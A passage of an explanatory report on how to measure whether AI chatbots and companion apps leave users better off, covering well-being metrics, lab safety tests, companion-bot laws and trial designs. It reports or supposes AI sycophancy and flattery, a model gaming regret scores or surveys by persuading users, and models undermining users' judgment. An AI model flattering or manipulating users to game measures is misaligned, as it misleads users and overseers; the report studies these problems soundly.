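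There are good reasons not to rely on WELLBYs alone. The Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* recommends a linear conversion, which gives a step from 2 to 3 the same value as a step from 8 to 9. Many people would say that helping someone at 2 matters more. Adding up WELLBYs also lets small gains for many users cancel out severe harm to a few. If people adapt to a loss, their ratings recover, so WELLBYs give the loss little weight even if those people would pay a lot to reverse it. Scale shift, where people change how they use the rating scale, can make the total too high or too low.

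A more practical objection is that multiplying an effect by millions of users multiplies any error in it. If a study overstates an app's effect by 0.01 points, which is far too little to notice, the total for 10 million users is overstated by 100,000 WELLBYs a year, or £1.3 billion. Even the 0.12-point gain would be hard to confirm. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the gain equals 0.06 SD, about the size of the effect of leaving Facebook, and a trial would need about 4,360 people per group to detect it reliably. WELLBYs are useful for comparing a fading effect with a lasting one, but much less so as a headline figure for how much good a company has done.

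### What users say AI is worth to them

Economists have a way of valuing AI that doesn't involve asking about happiness at all. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money, which they picked at random between $1 and $500. The answers imply that the average user would have needed $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying by the number of users gives the yearly consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it:

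$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the value of generative AI to its users at $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly. That might be because people are getting used to AI, or because the newest users value it less than the early enthusiasts do.

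Users' valuations vary widely around the average. In March, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12% of users turned down $500, and counting each of them at $500 accounts for nearly half of the average. The true total could be higher, since some of them might have refused $1,000.

All these answers were hypothetical, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that people may respond differently when real money is at stake. They also note that their estimate leaves out some effects on welfare, such as "digital addiction" and the loss or gain of expertise. Someone might want $500 to give up AI for a month because it has improved their life or because they can't face going without it, and the price alone doesn't show which. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, so the total also provides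 very little evidence about companion apps.

Converting the surplus to WELLBYs gives a rough check. The average user's $124.50 a month is about $1,500 a year, which, at $1.30 to the pound, is what the Treasury would pay for 0.09 WELLBYs. If the surplus showed up entirely as life satisfaction, AI would have to be raising the average user's rating by about 0.09 points, an effect too small for most AI trials so far to have detected. People in Zhao and colleagues' trial accepted $40 a week to give up AI, which suggests they valued it, but they became slightly less lonely without it.

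### Asking again later

A product can collect better evidence than a thumbs-up by asking users later, perhaps two weeks after a conversation, whether the time was well spent or whether they still think the advice was good. In 2021, YouTube described a similar method, in which it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as valuable. Since most people never fill in the survey, YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have answered. This corrects some of the faults of counting hours, but a rating of one video is much narrower than a judgment of how the month went.

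Missing answers are a serious weakness of user surveys. Suppose a companion app surveys 1,000 people and 200 reply, of whom 80% say their time was well spent. If only half of the other 800 would have agreed, the true figure is 56%. People who deleted the app because they disliked it are among the least likely to reply.

People also have difficulty judging how a product has affected them. In May 2026, Verasight asked 496 Americans how chatbots had affected their loneliness (*For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*, 2026). Ten percent said it had improved, 5% said it had worsened, 45% said it hadn't changed, and 40% said they had never used a chatbot. To answer correctly, users would need to know how lonely they would have been without chatbots. Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 SD, which is too small for most people to notice in themselves.

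*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a much bigger role for answers collected days or weeks after a conversation. It calls for AI companies to offer at least one mode that users can choose for help with their long-term well-being. Companies would judge this mode by whether users later had more clarity, less regret and more progress toward their goals, and would send follow-up questions to users who agreed to receive them. They would use the answers only to evaluate models at first, and would train models on them only after researchers had shown that the answers were valid.

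One of their examples is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply, and a rating of that reply alone would reward it. Repeated for weeks, it could keep the user from accepting that the person probably isn't interested. A company could instead compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that leave the user seeing the situation more clearly over those that end with "I wish I'd seen it sooner". Collecting these outcomes is expensive. A cheaper option is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's side, but researchers would first have to check that these scores predict better outcomes.

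Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and could become a form of surveillance. They reply that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits this. To limit paternalism, they would let users choose between an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks with them and one that challenges them, and switch whenever they like.

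The proposal is a sensible plan for measurement, but it includes no trial showing that such a mode makes anyone better off. Regret is also a flawed guide. Someone can regret good advice that turned out badly by chance, or feel no regret because they still believe something false, like the Claude users who gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them. A model trained to reduce regret might learn to persuade people that things had turned out well.

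### A small core set

If every company picks its own measures, nobody can compare their products. A short list of measures shared by all large trials would fix that, and researchers could still add others. The following list has 18 questions and would take a few minutes to answer.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (main outcome) | The British 0 to 10 question | People apply their own standards, and governments can compare the results |
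| Loneliness | The three-item scale and one direct question | Many people use companions to relieve it |
| Depression | PHQ-9 | Has a threshold for counting people who get clearly worse |
| Time with other people | Hours together in person in the past week | Shows displacement that mood can hide |
| Loss of control | Failed attempts to cut down, and lost sleep or missed commitments | Separates harm from heavy use |
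| Later endorsement | Whether they would choose to use the product as much again | Gives users the last word on their own use |

The PHQ-9's final question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so someone has to be ready to respond to the answers.

For each outcome, researchers should publish both the average and the share of people who got much worse. Some people's depression gets worse in any year, so only a comparison with the control group shows how many the product harmed. Suppose PHQ-9 depression scores rise by at least 6 points for 6% of the control group and 7% of the group with the companion. That would mean one extra person with clearly worse depression for every 100 users, or 10,000 people in an app with a million. A trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. A large company could run a trial that size, and smaller ones could pool their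 results if they used the same questions.

A fair objection to using life satisfaction as the main outcome is that it moves so little that a company could run a small trial, find no effect and declare its product harmless. Momentary mood would be more sensitive, but it responds to the short-lived pleasure that companies already measure too much. The better remedy is to publish the range of effects that the data can't rule out. A finding of "no significant effect" means little if that range includes a loss of life satisfaction as large as the one from unemployment.

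Gaming the survey is harder to prevent. A company could send it right after an unusually good conversation, or count only people who still use the app. Unlike earlier products, a companion could also spend the evening before the survey telling a user how much progress she has made. An independent team should therefore run the surveys outside the app, on dates the company doesn't know, and include former users.

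The company should also keep the core answers out of training. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed a test that relied on much the same feedback as its training, and regret scores would be just as unreliable a check if the model had learned to improve them. Anderson and colleagues hope to eventually train models on delayed outcomes, but they could use other follow-up questions for that.

Any list of outcomes also implies a view of the good life. Counting hours with other people seems to favor sociable people over a novelist who likes to be alone, or a disabled man for whom every outing is exhausting. Companies shouldn't combine the six results into one score, because they would have to choose how much friendship is worth in life satisfaction, and people reasonably disagree about that. They also shouldn't treat less time with others as a harm in itself. If the trial shows that the novelist sees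 fewer people but is as satisfied as before and would make the same choice again, she is better placed than the company to judge whether the change is bad.

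## What should labs and regulators require?

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on companion AI requires companies to find out whether their adult users are better off months later. The largest AI companies test their models for emotional harm before release, but nearly all of these tests assess what the model writes and don't follow the people who read it.

### What the labs test

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025. It is most concerned about people whose attachment to ChatGPT comes at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an automated test of the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. In a sample exchange, a user prefers talking to AI over real people, and the model answers that it is "here to add to the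 good things people give you, not replace them". An updated GPT-5 followed the company's policy in 97% of cases, up from 50% for the previous version.

That reply would get the same score whether the person who read it phoned a friend, ignored it or felt rebuffed. Even professionals don't always agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

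A newer test has an AI play a difficult user through a long conversation and counts the share of ChatGPT's messages that follow the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 96.1% for emotional reliance, down from 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considers the two comparable because the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, the chance of at least one bad reply over 20 messages would rise from about 20% to 55%, assuming each message is equally likely to fail. These conversations are deliberately hard, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary use, and OpenAI saw no increase in failures when it tried the model on real users.

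A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an improvement over Sol on the same kind of test. But on a separate set of voice conversations, OpenAI gave its newer voice model a worse score for emotional reliance than the older one (0.82 versus 0.88).

After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when users seem to like the new model. This is better than relying on thumbs-up ratings, but the promise doesn't set a score that a model has to reach. OpenAI has also measured outcomes in people's lives, in a month-long ChatGPT trial with MIT, but that was a research project, and new models don't have to pass a similar test.

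Anthropic has concentrated on sycophancy. In April 2026, it reported that an automated classifier had found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back. Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial conversations for training newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. So much else changed between the two models that Anthropic can't say how much the training helped.

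All of this comes from transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing users afterwards, which would be a first step towards measuring outcomes. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that people's messages became slightly more positive over a conversation. But people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later, which could produce that result even if they felt no better. The study didn't follow people over time or examine dependence.

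Anthropic has also released a test called Petri, which anyone can run on different companies' models. One AI model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of messages, and another grades the replies. Anthropic says its Claude 4.5 models were less sycophantic on Petri in November 2025 than every other leading model it tested.

The models did worse on a harder test. When Anthropic asked them to take over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. A model can do very well on one sycophancy test and badly on another. Petri also uses a simulated user, so it can't measure whether real users lose touch with their friends.

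Anthropic's release tests also cover self-harm and disordered eating, as described in the mental health section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These tests also grade the model's behavior.

Companion companies have disclosed very different things. Chai published its method for making conversations longer and the effect on retention, but neither shows whether users benefited. Flourish took part in a randomized trial that measured users' well-being. Most of the evidence about Replika and Character.AI users comes from outside researchers, who have had to rely on surveys, public posts and donated chats.

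### What the law makes companies measure

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm. As of September, only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the rest were due to start in 2027. More may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum follows their progress in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

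The table separates what the main rules and proposals make companies measure or report from what else they require.

| Rule | What companies must measure or report | What else they must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | How often they refer users to crisis services, each year from July 2027 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI and keep a suicide protocol |
| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Risks to children before each major release, plus an independent audit | Turn off lasting memory and push notifications for children by default |
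| New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025 | Nothing about well-being | Remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI |
| New York's S9051B, from January 2027 | Users' ages | Avoid 12 kinds of feature with users under 18 |
| EU AI Act's disclosure rule, in force since August 2026 | Nothing about well-being | Tell people that they are talking to an AI |
| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Users' emotions and dependence, plus a safety assessment for large services | Remind users to take a break after two hours |
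| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened in September 2025 | How seven companies test for harm | Nothing |
| GUARD Act, a US Senate bill from October 2025 | Users' ages | Keep minors off AI companions |

Some of these rules apply well beyond companion apps. California's rules cover any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so in *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect them to apply to some general-purpose assistants. Including assistants makes sense because most people who use AI for company use one.

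SB 243's yearly count of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that misses every suicidal user would report zero, and a rise from 1,000 referrals one year to 2,000 the next could mean that users are in more distress or that the company has become better at detecting it.

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, comes closer to what is needed. Before releasing a new or heavily modified chatbot, companies that let children use it must assess risks such as severe psychological harm and explain how they have reduced them. But these risks may not include a child slowly losing touch with friends, and a company could base much of its assessment on tests of the chatbot's replies. The independent auditor checks whether the company has followed the law rather than how its young users are doing.

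China's draft is the only one of these rules that makes companies assess dependence in all users. The drawback is that a company can't identify dependent users without monitoring everyone's emotions.

The Federal Trade Commission asked the seven companies in its inquiry how they make money from engagement and how they look for harmful effects before and after release. The commission can compel companies to hand over what they know, but an inquiry can't uncover a long-run effect that nobody has measured. The companies' answers go to the commission, and the public learns only what the commission publishes.

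Beyond requiring disclosure, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to users' mental well-being, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These requirements apply to a chatbot only if the service counts as a platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. In a non-binding vote in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent. Data protection law has had a more direct effect so far. Italy used it to fine Replika's maker €5 million, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

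*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress had done little to regulate AI by late October 2026. That month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Lawsuits like this can bring internal research to light, but they also give companies a reason not to do any, since a company that surveys its users and finds harm has produced evidence for the other side. This is probably the best argument for making measurement compulsory, because companies then can't protect themselves by staying ignorant.

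### What medicine does after approval

Drug regulators have dealt with slow harms for decades. The US approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial in which people taking it had more heart attacks and strokes than people taking a placebo. In the trial's original report, the difference appeared only after 18 months. Trials before approval rarely run that long. Under international guidelines for drugs that people take for years, companies should treat 300 to 600 patients for six months and at least 100 for a year, which is far too few to find a rare harm.

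Regulators therefore continue to monitor drugs after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days. The Food and Drug Administration can also order further studies and search medical records for patterns that individual doctors would miss.

Chatbots differ from drugs in two ways that matter for regulation. Vioxx was the same chemical in 2004 as in 1999, while the default model in ChatGPT changed in May, June and August 2026. By the end of a 12-week trial of the May version, two successors would already have been released. But unlike a drug company, an AI company can switch a feature on for a random group of users and contact all of them later at little cost. Long-run evidence should therefore be cheaper to collect for a chatbot than for a pill, as long as researchers study features rather than model versions.

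### Delayed surveys and published holdouts

The lightest requirement would be for every company to survey a random sample of users after one, six and twelve months, including people who have left, using the same core questions. Paying 2,000 people $10 for each of the three surveys would cost $60,000, which most companies could afford, though a two-person startup might not. The requirement wouldn't restrict adults' choices, and the questions would still apply when a company changed its model, because they are about the user's life.

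A survey of users' mental health could give the company a list of its depressed customers, so an outside team should hold the answers to protect their privacy. The bigger weakness is that a survey alone has no comparison group, so it can reveal a possible problem but can't show what caused it.

Companies could measure a feature's long-run effect on well-being by surveying people in a long-running holdout, a group of users who don't get the feature, and comparing them with users who do. Facebook has kept a holdout like this for ads. A regulator could require companies to register each long holdout of a feature that might deepen attachment, such as lasting memory, and to publish the feature's effect on well-being. If companies had to register holdouts at the start, they couldn't hide bad results.

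Holdouts work better for large companies, because detecting small effects takes many users. If an app with 100,000 users holds back 0.5% of them and 30% of that group answer the survey, it gets 150 replies. With 150 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 SD or more, which is larger than almost any effect in the AI trials. With 100 million users, the same percentages give 150,000 replies per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. Small companies could pool their results if they tested similar features.

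Users in a holdout should know that the company runs such tests, and nobody should go without crisis protections for an experiment. The company would still choose what to test, and it might pick only features it expected to look good.

### Researcher access and incident reports

Giving outside researchers access to companion chats would reduce the company's control over the evidence. But few records are as private, and removing names from a year of someone's chats doesn't make them anonymous. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Character.AI users to donate their chat histories, but people who agree may not be typical users.

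Researchers can often judge lasting effects without reading users' chats. With users' consent, a company could tell an independent team how long each person used the product and which group they were assigned to in a randomized experiment, and the team could link this to its own surveys. That would be more useful than millions of transcripts with no record of how users fared afterward. But the staff time and secure computers required could burden a small firm. An independent body should decide which researchers get access, because the company may favor friendly ones.

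Under incident reporting, companies would have to report individual cases of serious harm, such as a suicide or psychotic episode, in which the product may have played a part. Even a very small company could do this, and the reports could reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, an app with 10 million users would have about 1,000 cases.

Reports can't show how many cases the product caused. If, hypothetically, 2 in 1,000 adults needed psychiatric hospital care each year whether or not they used AI, a million users would include about 2,000 such cases. If a companion caused another 50, the total would rise by about as much as it might vary by chance. Publicity also affects reporting, because a family that has read about a lawsuit is more likely to see a connection. Reports also miss the slow losses that adaptation research focuses on most, such as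 a man gradually ceasing to call his brother, because nobody files an incident report about them.

### Monitoring and trials before release

Monitoring means looking for harm among all users without waiting for someone to report it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or 150,000 people for every 100 million. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe signs that Claude might be undermining the user's judgment in fewer than one in 1,000. The share with at least some sign of this had risen over time, a trend a regulator would want to know about.

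Rare problems are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are too attached, and that an automated detector catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,120 people, of whom only 120, or 11%, would be too attached. The raw count would be more than seven times the true number. If the company then interrupted everyone it had flagged, it would mostly bother people who were fine.

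Companies will also optimize for any measure that regulators require. If regulators ranked companies by how rarely their chatbots' replies encouraged attachment, a company could make its chatbot recommend calling a friend in every other message. Its score would improve even if nobody made the call, and people who use a companion happily would get a worse product. Anthropic faced a mild version of this trade-off when Haiku's pushback began to annoy people. Requiring companies to publish several independently collected outcomes is safer than setting a pass mark for one.

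The most demanding requirement would be a randomized trial lasting several weeks before release. It would protect people from a harmful feature before millions had used it, and a company can fix a product before launch more easily than it can abandon a popular one afterward. A trial that cost $450,000, like the one of evening messages, would be trivial for OpenAI but could put a small competitor out of business. Requiring a trial would also delay any benefits, and six weeks would still be too short to detect a harm like the one from Vioxx.

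The evidence so far doesn't justify delaying every new model for adults. Average effects in the trials are close to zero, and adults are free to do many things that are worse for them. Denton and colleagues also point out that long-run results usually arrive after developers have finished the model and rarely influence the next one. A company can avoid much of the delay by running the trial as part of the launch, giving a new feature to a random half of its users, making the other half wait six months, and publishing the difference between the two groups.

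The regulatory burden should depend on how much people use a product as well as how many use it. An app with 100,000 users who each spend two hours a day on it accounts for 200,000 hours a day. An assistant with a million users who each spend five minutes a day on it accounts for about 83,000. A rule based only on the number of users could exempt the app and cover the assistant.

A reasonable set of rules for adult use would require companies to report serious incidents involving any companion product. Companies whose products exceed a threshold of total hours of use would also have to run independent surveys and randomize the launch of features designed to bring people back or deepen attachment. Approved researchers would check the results. Regulators could demand a trial before release when earlier evidence pointed to harm, for example if a similar feature had already made people lonelier.

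### Children and teenagers

The case for caution is stronger with minors, because respect for adult choice doesn't apply to a 13-year-old. Yet the trials have mostly recruited adults, including college students, so researchers know least about minors.

OpenAI now publishes separate tests for users under 18 and trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on the hardest conversations about emotional reliance, and GPT-6 Astra later did better. These tests also grade the models' replies. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or older.

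New York's new law bans some chatbot features outright. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and using what a child confided the day before among the restricted features. The bill's sponsor worried about chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves. Banning such appeals for children is easy to defend, because there is decent evidence that they keep adults talking without adding to their enjoyment. The case for banning memory is weaker. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of adults, memory made no difference to enjoyment or health, and a chatbot that forgets a child's allergy or recent bereavement could be worse for that child.

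Rules that protect children also burden adults, because a company can't treat children differently without knowing which users are children. Brinsa writes that every user in New York gets the child's version until proven an adult. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one way to prove age without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards. California likewise lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the children's rules to everyone. Someone who wants to keep their use of a companion private may not trust either arrangement, and some teenagers will find an app that doesn't check ages.

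Testing on minors needs consent from both the parent and the child. Companies could begin with adults aged 18 to 21 and move to older teenagers only if the results were good. Researchers could study features that teenagers already have by randomly turning some off, which exposes no one to anything new. It seems fair to require such evidence before a company gives minors a feature meant to deepen attachment, even if that delays the feature by a year.

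Researchers could also learn from the new state laws. New York's bans start on January 1, 2027, most of California's new duties start in July, and many states have no such law. Researchers could survey teenagers in all three groups to see whether their loneliness, sleep and time with friends begin to diverge. The comparison would be rough, because the laws differ and companies may apply the strictest rules everywhere. They would also need to know how the teenagers were doing before the rules changed, so the New York survey would have to start within the next few weeks.
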